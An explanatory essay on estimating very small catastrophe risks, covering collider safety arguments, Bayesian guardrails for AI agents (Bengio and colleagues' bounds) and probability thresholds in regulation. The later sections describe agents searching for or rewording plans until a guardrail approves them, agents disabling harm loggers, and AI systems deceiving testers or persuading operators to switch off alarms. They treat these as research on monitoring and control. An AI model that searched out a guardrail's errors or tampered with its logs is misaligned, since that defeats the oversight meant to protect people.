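Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, for example, astronomers need a theory of gravity, a model of the asteroid's path and correct arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. A model failed in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had neglected reactions involving one form of lithium. NASA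 lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The probability that the whole argument is sound is the product of the probabilities that each part is sound. Ord and colleagues found no reliable error rates for risk assessments, so they used figures from other fields. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. These figures make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw seem reasonable, or even optimistic, but they don't measure how often experts on a particular hazard are wrong.

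### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

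In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had relied on the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for survivorship. They corrected for this and put the risk from such experiments below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues note that the collider had by then run for five years on a flawed report. But the new estimate was lower than the old one, so correcting this flaw did not reveal a greater risk. If Thomas's argument about survivorship is right, the Earth's survival was good evidence all along.

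The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised the fear that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this in 2008 with three arguments:

1. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, cause similar collisions in the atmosphere, and the Earth would have stopped and held any charged black holes they made. The Earth has survived, so charged black holes must be harmless.
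3. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each argument is a backup for the ones before it. If each had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. If a tenth of each argument's failures had a cause that made all three fail, that chance would be about one in 1,000. The third argument helps most because it relies on observed stars, while the first two rely mainly on theories about black holes.

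Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted more analysis before the LHC started. In one illustration, they set the acceptable risk at 1,000 expected deaths, equivalent to a probability of about 1.5 in 10 million of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive. If the whole safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

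The physicists never published a probability of an LHC disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano told a conference that it was less than one in 10⁴⁰. That is too small to be a reasonable estimate of the total risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger. The LHC has since run for more than a decade without a disaster, but it probably would have done so even if the risk were one in 1,000 per year.

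### The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed

The least certain number in the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. The table changes only this number from the first example.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
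| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

The total varies by a factor of 50,000, so the formula partly replaces one guess with another.

The answer also depends on what counts as a flaw. If every rounding error counts, flaws are common, but most of them leave the conclusion intact and barely change the chance of disaster. Flaws are rarer if they include only errors that destroy the reason for the low estimate, and the chance of disaster given such a flaw is whatever a reasonable person would believe without the argument. Multiplying the 11% error rate for published statistics by a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster gives about 1 in 9,000, which is far too high if most of those errors are harmless.

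Sometimes there is evidence of how likely trouble is without a safety argument. An operator can count, for example, how often software installations cause trouble at plants that did no safety analysis. When no such record exists, people have to judge whether there is a plausible route to disaster. Ord and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that their formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Colliders are different because physicists had described possible mechanisms for disaster. The philosopher Robert Crease argues in *Unknown unknowns* (2016) that people who cite unknown dangers as a reason to close colliders do science a disservice. His criticism is fair when nobody can name a mechanism for the danger.

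The formula still has a practical advantage, because its larger numbers are easier to test against a track record than the original estimate is. Suppose that, if the safety argument for the waterworks software is flawed, each installation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of 10,000 installations without a catastrophe would be only about 1 in 22,000 if the argument were flawed. After such a record, the probability of a flaw of this kind falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22 million, and the total risk returns to about 1 in a billion. But the record provides no evidence about a flaw that affects only a new version of the software.

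A guardrail can't fully correct for model error by itself, because its world model can average over the theories it includes but not over the possibility that all of them are wrong. Adding a flat one in a million to every estimate would block every action, as would setting a minimum probability. To allow an action, the guardrail's operators would need an independent reason to think it safe, such as a physical limit on how much chlorine the pump can deliver.

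### Rival theories with the same past

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more radical criticism. Its author calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same number from the same evidence, and argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe, unlike that of a large asteroid impact, is not canonical.

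Bayes' theorem updates the odds between two theories by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. Suppose one theory puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 50% and the other at 0.1%, but both predict no catastrophe until AI systems become far more capable. The years without a catastrophe so far are equally probable under both theories, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who started out 80% confident in the first theory still estimates the risk at 40%, and someone who started out 5% confident still estimates it at 2.6%. Ten more years without a catastrophe would leave both estimates unchanged if AI systems had not yet become that capable. Those ten years would count against a theory with a steady risk of 10% per year, under which they had only a 35% chance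 of happening.

New evidence may not lead the two people to agree either. In the post's example, an AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software. The person using one framework sees this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, while the person using the other sees it as a warning that will lead to better regulation.

Averaging over many theories doesn't solve the problem if the starting weights depend on the framework. A common approach gives simpler theories more weight, but a theory that is short in one formal language can be long in another. Ten extra binary digits in a theory's description lower its weight by a factor of about 1,000. The length of a program that translates between the two languages limits how much a theory's length can differ.

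The post also claims that no computer program can correctly classify every simulated future by whether humanity has permanently lost its potential, because a recovery could always come later. This is a problem for definitions that involve permanence, but not for one like "an overdose of chlorine reaches people's homes".

In the comments, one reader imagined a planet that had never been hit by a meteor, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon approaching. They could work out the danger from physics. The reader argued that everyday evidence about algorithms, economics and politics similarly bears on the mechanisms of an AI catastrophe. The author agreed about the meteor but replied that people dispute the mechanisms of AI catastrophe, so evidence helps only if the rival theories make different predictions about it. People can also accept surprising evidence without changing their conclusion.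 For example, someone who learns that AI systems deceive their testers can still expect institutions to contain those systems.

The author is right that a large amount of data is not enough. But the post assumes, without proving it, that evidence cannot distinguish the theories. A theory that predicted deception before anyone saw it should gain some credit over one that its supporters had to revise afterwards. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts a similar argument by Karl Popper about physics. He argued that the evidence available in 1917 fitted Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity equally well, so it could not change which one a Bayesian preferred. Two years later, astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight, on which the theories disagreed, and the evidence no longer fitted both equally well.

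By the same logic, the post proposes that people with rival theories agree in advance on an early sign of catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. This is a good suggestion whether or not the rest of the argument holds.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

If the evidence fits several theories, an analyst can report a range. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) describes partial identification, a method that reports the bounds implied by the data and well-supported assumptions. Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 waterworks whether their last installation caused a dosing error. Nine say yes, 891 say no and 100 don't reply. Without assumptions about the 100 that didn't reply, the error rate lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. Surveying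 more waterworks would not narrow this range if a tenth of them still didn't reply.

Manski criticises researchers for "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. One form is wishful extrapolation, which uses untenable assumptions to go beyond the data. He also doubts that simplicity is a good reason to choose among theories that fit the data, since he knows of no serious basis for thinking simpler theories are more likely to be true.

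Imprecise probability, a related idea from philosophy, represents a person's belief by a set of probabilities. Someone who can't choose between the two starting points in the AI example could hold the whole range from 2.6% to 40%. But the range depends on which starting points are included. If every possible starting point is included, the range for next year's risk runs from almost 0% to almost 100%, and no clean record, however long, can narrow it.

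People still have to decide when the range is wide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the Challenger launch, argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. If the range for the installation at the waterworks runs from one in 10 million to one in 10,000, it includes the harm threshold. The operator at least learns that the decision depends on a choice the data can't settle, which a single estimate of one in 3 million would hide.

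### Mid-air collisions and hydrogen bombs

Some estimates for events with no record have later looked reasonable. At the National Academies workshop, the insurance analyst Markus Gesmann described an early attempt to insure airlines against mid-air collisions. A simple Bayesian model gave about a 14% chance of a collision per year. Between 1955 and 2015 there were 11 collisions that killed more than 100 people, a rate of 18% per year.

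The 14% seems to be a later reconstruction. Gesmann's *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet* (2015) shows the calculation. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees five years without a collision should put the chance of one in the next year at 1/7, with an upper limit of 39%. Laurence Longley-Cook, the actuary who faced the question, used data on general airline accidents. According to Goldman's *Bayes' Gift*, he wrote in January 1955 that his company could expect "anything from 0 to 4" collisions over the next ten years.

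Longley-Cook's forecast did well. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956 and two more over New York in 1960. But the event had closer precedents than the story suggests. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Midair Collisions in U.S. Civil Aviation* (1961) lists 303 collisions between 1938 and 1954, 19 of which involved airline aircraft. One in 1949 killed all 55 people on an airliner that hit a small plane. Two scheduled airliners had also collided in 1953, without any deaths, so the record lacked only a fatal collision of that kind.

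The simple formula deserves less credit because it gives 14% for any event that has not happened in five years, including the destruction of London by an asteroid. Its estimate was close to the later rate partly by luck, and people retell the story because the answer turned out well.

Goldman also describes a 1950s estimate of the risk that an American hydrogen bomb would explode by accident. The statistician R. A. Fisher thought he could not judge the probability until such an accident had happened. Albert Madansky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, looked at accidents involving unarmed nuclear weapons and concluded that even a tiny chance per opportunity becomes significant over enough opportunities. For example, a one-in-a-million chance with 10,000 opportunities in five years gives a total risk of about 1%. In 1958 he and his colleague Fred Iklé persuaded the Air Force general Curtis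 LeMay to adopt new precautions. Nobody can say whether the 1% was accurate, but an estimate ten times lower might still have justified the precautions, because they cost little.

### Testing "unique" events as a group

Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* quotes Tetlock's reply to people who say that nobody can assign probabilities to unique events. He proposes collecting all the events that these critics call unique and checking whether forecasters do well on the whole set. The US intelligence agencies' research arm did something like this in tournaments from 2011 to 2015, with questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers and won every year. He reports that the best forecasters were fairly well calibrated and stayed that way.

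This refutes the claim that probabilities for one-off events are meaningless. But in a similar set of one-in-a-million catastrophes, probably none would have happened, so there would be no occurrences to check the estimates against.

Tetlock's idea can still test the kind of error that Ord and colleagues describe. Suppose a regulator listed 100 safety claims, each putting a disaster at one in a million per year, and followed them for 50 years. If the claims were right, the chance of any disaster in those 5,000 years of results would be only about 0.5%, so a single disaster would be strong evidence that at least some of the claims were far too low. If there were none, the regulator could conclude from the rule of three only that the average rate was probably below about one in 1,700 per year. The regulator would have to write the list in advance, since a list made later would tend to include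 claims that became known because they failed. People remember the Shuttle managers' estimate of one in 100,000, for example, mainly because Challenger was lost.

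## What a guardrail built on a world model can guarantee

A guardrail can average over the theories in its world model, or it can judge an action by the still plausible theory that gives the action the highest probability of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out when the second method gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

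The theories a guardrail considers are like a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. If the committee takes a majority vote, it can overrule the one member who correctly expects harm. If it goes by the member who expects the most harm, its estimate can't be too low. But a large enough committee will always include someone who expects disaster, so the guardrail has to ignore theories that the evidence has made implausible, and the mathematics determines how many it can safely ignore.

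Suppose the world model has two theories about the installation at the waterworks. Under the first, the software and the pump use the same units, and the chance of an overdose is one in a billion. Under the second, the software misreads the units, and the chance is 10%. The second theory has a posterior probability of one in a million. The average chance, weighted by posterior probability, is about one in 10 million, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the installation, while one that uses the second theory's estimate blocks it.

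### A bound for independent data

The simpler of the two bounds assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the probability of harm from the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are about one in a billion and one in 10 million, so the guardrail uses the second theory's 10%. If the second theory's posterior were one in a billion, its product would be one in 10 billion, and the guardrail would use the first theory's figure and allow the installation.

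With enough data, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior. The theory that the guardrail picks has a posterior no higher than this, but its posterior multiplied by its probability of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Its probability of harm must therefore be at least as high as the true one.

The theorem does not give the number of observations this takes. If the software does misread the units but the posterior probability of that theory is still one in a billion, the guardrail will allow a 10% chance of an overdose. Independent observations are also unrealistic for an AI agent, because its actions change what it observes next.

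### A bound for changing data

The other bound applies from the start, even if the data change over time. It relies on a limit on how far the evidence can mislead the guardrail.

Suppose a coin is fair and a rival theory gives heads a probability of 80%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the rival over the true theory by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. The rival's odds can therefore rise for a while, like a player's money in a fair game, but on average they stay the same.

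Bengio and colleagues compare 1 divided by the true theory's posterior to the price of a stock that no trading strategy can profit from on average. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, an investor could make a profit on average by buying at the start and selling if it reached that level. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below 1% of its starting value is therefore at most 1%. More generally, for any small probability *δ*, the posterior stays above *δ* times its starting value forever with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*.

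To make a list that will probably always include the true theory, the guardrail can rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory is always on the list. In that case, the highest probability of harm under any listed theory is an upper bound on the true probability of harm, for every action at every time.

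### What the bound costs

If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million and *δ* is 1%, then *α* must be below one in 100 million, and the list can contain up to about 100 million theories. Any one of them can block an action. For example, a theory with a posterior of one in 50 million that predicts a 10% chance of an overdose adds only one in 500 million to the average, but it is enough to block the installation.

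Bengio and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need the list, but it divides by *δ* times the starting probability, which here means multiplying by 100 million. If a theory has nearly all the posterior weight and puts the chance of harm at one in a billion, the bound would be 10%.

A 1% chance that the bound fails at some point is also large compared with a harm threshold of one in a million, although a failed bound does not necessarily lead to harm. Lowering *δ* to one in a million would require an *α* below one in a trillion.

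One in a million is also a high starting probability. If each extra binary digit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, a theory of 20 digits, enough to store two letters of text, starts at about one in a million. A theory of 1,000 digits starts at about 10⁻³⁰¹. Data can raise the true theory's probability before the guardrail goes into use, and the guarantee can then start from the higher value. But we don't know which theory is true, so we can't set *α* to match its probability.

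### Four assumptions

The bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the original list and starts with a probability above zero. Without it, more data may not help. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories allowed are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. The posterior will keep swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. A guardrail whose theories all leave out a novel mechanism has the same problem, and even its most cautious theory may underestimate the risk.

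A longer list of theories makes realizability more plausible. The group's 2026 design allows any causal model that can be written in words, mathematics or computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. But the theories' probabilities must add up to 1, so a longer list usually leaves less probability for the true theory, and the guardrail must then take less plausible theories into account.

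The list also has to be countable, meaning someone could in principle number the theories one by one. If a pump's failure rate could be any number between 0 and 1, there would be too many theories to number, and a smooth prior would give each exact rate a probability of zero. Designers can round the rates, but then the true rate is probably not on the list.

The proofs also use the exact posterior, which a neural network can only approximate. Bengio and colleagues note that finding the right list of theories is much harder still.

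Finally, the guardrail needs a definition of harm. The world model could learn one from records of harm, but an agent might interfere with the records. Suppose one theory counts an overdose as harm when it happens, and another only when the chlorine logger records it. As long as the logger works, the data can't distinguish the two theories, so their relative probabilities don't change. With a small enough *α*, both will probably stay on the list until the logger first fails. If the correct definition of harm includes disabling the logger, the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable it.

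When rival theories agree about the past, as in the dispute over AI catastrophe, the changing-data bound therefore uses the most pessimistic one and doesn't need evidence to choose between them. However, a false theory that fits all the data and treats a harmless action as dangerous may stay on the list indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an open problem and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

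### The exploding bandit

They tested the bounds on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The agent had ten actions and up to 25 steps per episode. Each action had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list, one of 1,024 possible, determined which features counted towards the reward. The reward was the number of those features the action had, plus random noise. If the reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous.

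The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several harm thresholds. One of them cheated by using the true theory, as a benchmark.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | Near zero at low thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than averaging at larger thresholds |
| Average over the posterior | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than cheating at larger thresholds |
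| Independent-data bound | Few | Low |
| Changing-data bound, *α* near 0 | Few | Low |
| Changing-data bound, *α* near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths cut it |

With intermediate values of *α*, the changing-data bound did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The independent-data bound was very cautious, even though the data did not meet its assumptions.

Even the cheating guardrail often let the agent die at a threshold of 10%, because the risk accumulates. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying.

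Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the changing-data bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. When *α* was large, this happened much more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a 50% true probability of harm, a large *α* usually made the bound too low. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous actions, so the average again hid the most important errors.

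The experiment shows the trade-off, but under easy conditions. The true theory was always on the list, with a starting probability of one in 1,024, and a computer could work with all the theories. Harm was also common, with probabilities such as 10% and 50%. If every action had carried a one-in-a-million risk, 10,000 full episodes would have produced about 0.25 explosions on average. The researchers could test rare harm with the same set-up by raising the explosion level. An action whose average reward is 4.75 units below that level explodes about once in a million tries, and they could compare each bound with that known probability.

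### Whether training could produce a dangerous predictor

The bounds take the posterior as given. Bengio and colleagues (2026) ask whether training a network to approximate the posterior could produce one that underestimates harm in a coordinated way, as if it had a goal of its own. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, rather than releasing nothing, would raise the log-odds of a harmful event by more than a set amount over the whole period of use.

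Their main theorem groups all possible predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, times the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is at most one in a billion and training can multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

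Nobody can compute either number directly, so the paper argues that both should be small. A dangerous predictor needs a particular pattern of errors, and few predictors should have that pattern by accident. Training should not favour it either, because the design never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

For example, the paper describes a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure has the same weakness as the fault tree with two chlorine sensors. If one predictor in 1,000 misreads a whole style of conversation as harmless, all 10,000 errors have a common cause, and the share is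 about one in 1,000. The paper acknowledges that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, but says it is probably rare.

The argument also covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones. It doesn't cover an ordinary mistake caused by too little data or computing power, and at the waterworks one such mistake could be enough to cause harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

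Researchers could test the argument by training many predictors from random starting points and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. The test worlds would need to be simple enough for researchers to compute the posterior, because the definition of a dangerous predictor depends on it.

### Safe according to the posterior

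The theorem's guarantee holds only relative to the posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards the posterior misses. Suppose the software misreads the units at some plants and the true risk per installation is one in 10,000. A predictor that matches a posterior of one in a billion still counts as perfectly accurate.

The design also requires every future event to share a causal mechanism with some past event, so that what the predictor learned from the past still applies. Bengio and colleagues justify this on the grounds that causal laws don't change. The assumption is reasonable for chemistry, since chlorine will react with water next year as it did last year. It helps less with the first AI agent able to persuade an operator to switch off an alarm. Even if the laws of psychology stay the same, past data may contain little evidence of how they apply to such an agent.

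Finally, the paper has to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk within the limit for the whole period of use, since checking each output separately doesn't ensure this. One remedy is to divide a fixed risk budget among the outputs. If the whole deployment may multiply the odds of harm by at most ten, the budget is ln 10, or about 2.3 in log-odds. Divided evenly among 10,000 outputs, this lets each one raise the log-odds by about 0.00023, which increases a small probability of harm by only about 0.023% of its value. A guardrail would need extremely precise estimates to detect such a change. Operators would also have to show that the separate increases add up to the total, as this method requires.

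### Agents that search for a plan the guardrail allows

An agent can make a guardrail's rare errors much more common by searching for them. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that proposes 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). With 5,000 plans, the chance is more than 99%.

The agent may reword or rearrange a blocked plan until the guardrail accepts it, just to finish its task and without intending harm. Decision analysts call a related effect the optimizer's curse. When people choose the option with the best estimate, that estimate is too favourable on average, because options with favourable errors are more likely to be chosen.

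Suppose a guardrail blocks any plan whose estimated probability of catastrophe is above one in a million. An agent's plans each have a true probability of one in 10,000, and the guardrail's estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors in the logarithm of the estimate are normally distributed, with a factor of ten as one standard deviation, about 2.3% of the estimates fall below the threshold. The agent then needs 44 attempts on average to get a plan approved, and that plan is a hundred times more dangerous than the threshold allows. A calibration check on ordinary proposals could miss this, because ordinary proposals do not come from a search for low estimates.

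The changing-data bound would withstand such a search if its assumptions held. It covers every action at once, so as long as the true theory is on the list, the agent cannot find an action whose risk is underestimated. A neural network's approximation does not have this protection. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem to make sure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

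The 2026 argument does not solve this problem. According to it, overconfident answers will become rare among the queries that arise in use, but an agent that searches for overconfident answers changes which queries arise. The paper states that it does not cover adversarial queries or the safety of agents built around the predictor. Yet LawZero expects the predictor to monitor other companies' most advanced AI systems, which may be very good at finding such answers.

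### Proposed remedies

Bengio and colleagues recommend a margin for error, which means setting the guardrail's threshold well below the risk that its designers would accept. In the example of 1,000 plans that each have a true risk of one in 10,000, lowering the threshold from one in a million to one in 100 million would reduce the chance that the guardrail allows at least one of them from near certainty to about 3%. But it would then also block 84% of plans with a true risk of one in 10 million, which are safe enough to allow. The calculation also assumes that errors are random. If the world model omits a hazard, its estimate could be too low by any amount, so a margin gives little protection.

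They also suggest withholding outputs when the predictor is very uncertain, and estimating the predictor's error so that the threshold can adapt to it. The error estimate would need testing too, since an agent could search for actions where the estimate is too low.

Operators can also limit how many plans an agent may propose. To keep the chance of approving any of 1,000 harmful plans below 1%, the guardrail must pass fewer than one such plan in 100,000. If the agent may propose only ten, one in 1,000 is enough. The operator has to count refused plans toward the limit and count a reworded plan as a new one. Developers should also avoid rewarding an agent during training for getting plans approved, because that would teach it to find the guardrail's errors.

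Testers can run the search themselves before release. If they try 1,000 harmful plans and the guardrail blocks them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its error rate. At that rate, an agent with 1,000 attempts would still have a 95% chance of getting a harmful plan through. To show that the agent's chance is below 1%, the testers would need to try about 300,000 harmful plans and have the guardrail block every one. That result would apply to the agent only if it searches no better than the testers do.

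## Whether safety rules should rest on probability thresholds that cannot be checked

If operators can't show that a guardrail's smallest probability estimates are right, they have to decide whether to base a rule on them. Operators accept some risk whenever they go ahead with an action, and supporters of using the estimates argue that a number makes that risk explicit. They add that cautious estimates can rank actions correctly even when the numbers are wrong.

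### The case for a number

Allowing an installation at the waterworks means accepting some chance of poisoning people, whether or not anyone writes that chance down. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the same point about companies that release AI models. A company might be accepting, for example, a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will obtain a biological weapon. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the number belongs in the rule. A rule requiring two sensors on every chlorine pump also allows some risk, without stating how much.

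Numerical thresholds reveal disagreements that words would hide. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Regulators can also use probability estimates to decide where safety money would do the most good, but only if the estimates have similar errors. If one plant's analyst left out common-cause failures, the regulator could send the money to the wrong plant.

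Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of dangerous AI systems to provide quantitative guarantees. Each guarantee needs a world model, a verifier and a mathematical description of acceptable effects. The verifier proves that the system's effects are acceptable according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that they aren't. Developers would have to state their assumptions, which regulators and the public could then challenge. At the waterworks, an engineer could dispute the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. Exposing assumptions to challenge is a good reason to write out the calculation, whether or not any decision depends on the final number.

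Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. But engineers could check that theory by counting collapses, because there are many bridges and people notice when one falls. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, argues in a talk called *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. Drug regulators, however, rely on trials that often include a few thousand patients. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the rule of three implies only that its rate is probably below one in 1,000.

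The argument about ranking is the most useful for a guardrail. Even if all the guardrail's estimates were a hundred times too high, it would still rank the safest of ten plans first. The exercise at the ammonia plant gives the argument some support, because the teams agreed more on how to rank the accidents by likelihood than on how likely each one was.

But the ranking is reliable only if the errors are similar for every action. Suppose the guardrail estimates the risk of installing new software at one in 10 million and the risk of adjusting the chlorine dose by hand at one in a million. If the software misreads the units at some plants and its true risk is one in 10,000, the ranking is backwards. A very cautious method can also fail to rank the actions, because one pessimistic theory might give them all the same 10% risk.

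### How a limit can fail

A limit fixed in advance stops a company from seeing an estimate and then deciding that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate. The company can get one by repeating the analysis, just as an agent can get a dangerous plan past a guardrail by trying repeatedly. If a product's true risk is ten times the limit and honest analyses have the same spread of errors as the guardrail's estimates in that example, one analysis has about a 16% chance of coming out below the limit. If the company commissions ten independent analyses and submits the lowest, the chance is about 82%, even though nobody has falsified anything.

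A regulator can reduce this problem by choosing the analysts, or by requiring the company to register each analysis before starting it. Koessler and colleagues also suggest giving each step of a risk, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, to a different assessor. Each assessor would have to estimate the probability of their step given that the earlier steps had happened, as in the six-step example at the waterworks.

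People can also be reassured by a calculated number about hazards it doesn't cover. Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used the tool PropCheck to prove that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure only from 50% to 40%.

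Dickson concludes that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach for the most important AI threats. In 2022, for example, researchers at the forefront of the field simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* said that some proposals for checking DNA are far beyond the state of the art.

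A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Their paper does propose this, but it also describes an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set bound. Dickson's criticism seems right about that system. It is weaker against the synthesiser, because comparing a sequence with a list doesn't require simulating a body, though the list won't include a pathogen nobody has thought of.

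Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 90%. Guaranteeing a risk below one in a million over the same 1,000 steps would require an *ε* of about one in a billion. Someone has to supply that value of *ε*, which is even harder to check than the one-in-a-million risk.

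Small risks also add up across actions. If AI agents take a billion actions a year and a guardrail allows each one a catastrophe risk of up to one in a million, it allows up to 1,000 expected catastrophes a year. The real total would probably be much lower, since most actions are far below the limit, but the limit doesn't ensure this. Keeping the expected number to at most one per century would require a limit of one in 100 billion per action. By the rule of three, operators would need 300 billion actions without a catastrophe to support the claim that the average risk is that low.

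Dividing an activity into parts creates a similar problem, because each part can be within its limit while the total is too high. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the sum of the old limits.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators use numbers

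Regulators derived the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from accident counts. The record showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. Nobody can test a single system to that level, but accident counts for whole fleets can show whether the total rate of accidents caused by aircraft systems is far too high.

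Section 25.1709 of the US aircraft rules, which covers wiring, adds a design requirement to its probability threshold. Each catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, and no single failure may cause it. An engineer who calculates that the failure of one wire would cause a crash only once in 10 billion hours still has to change the design.

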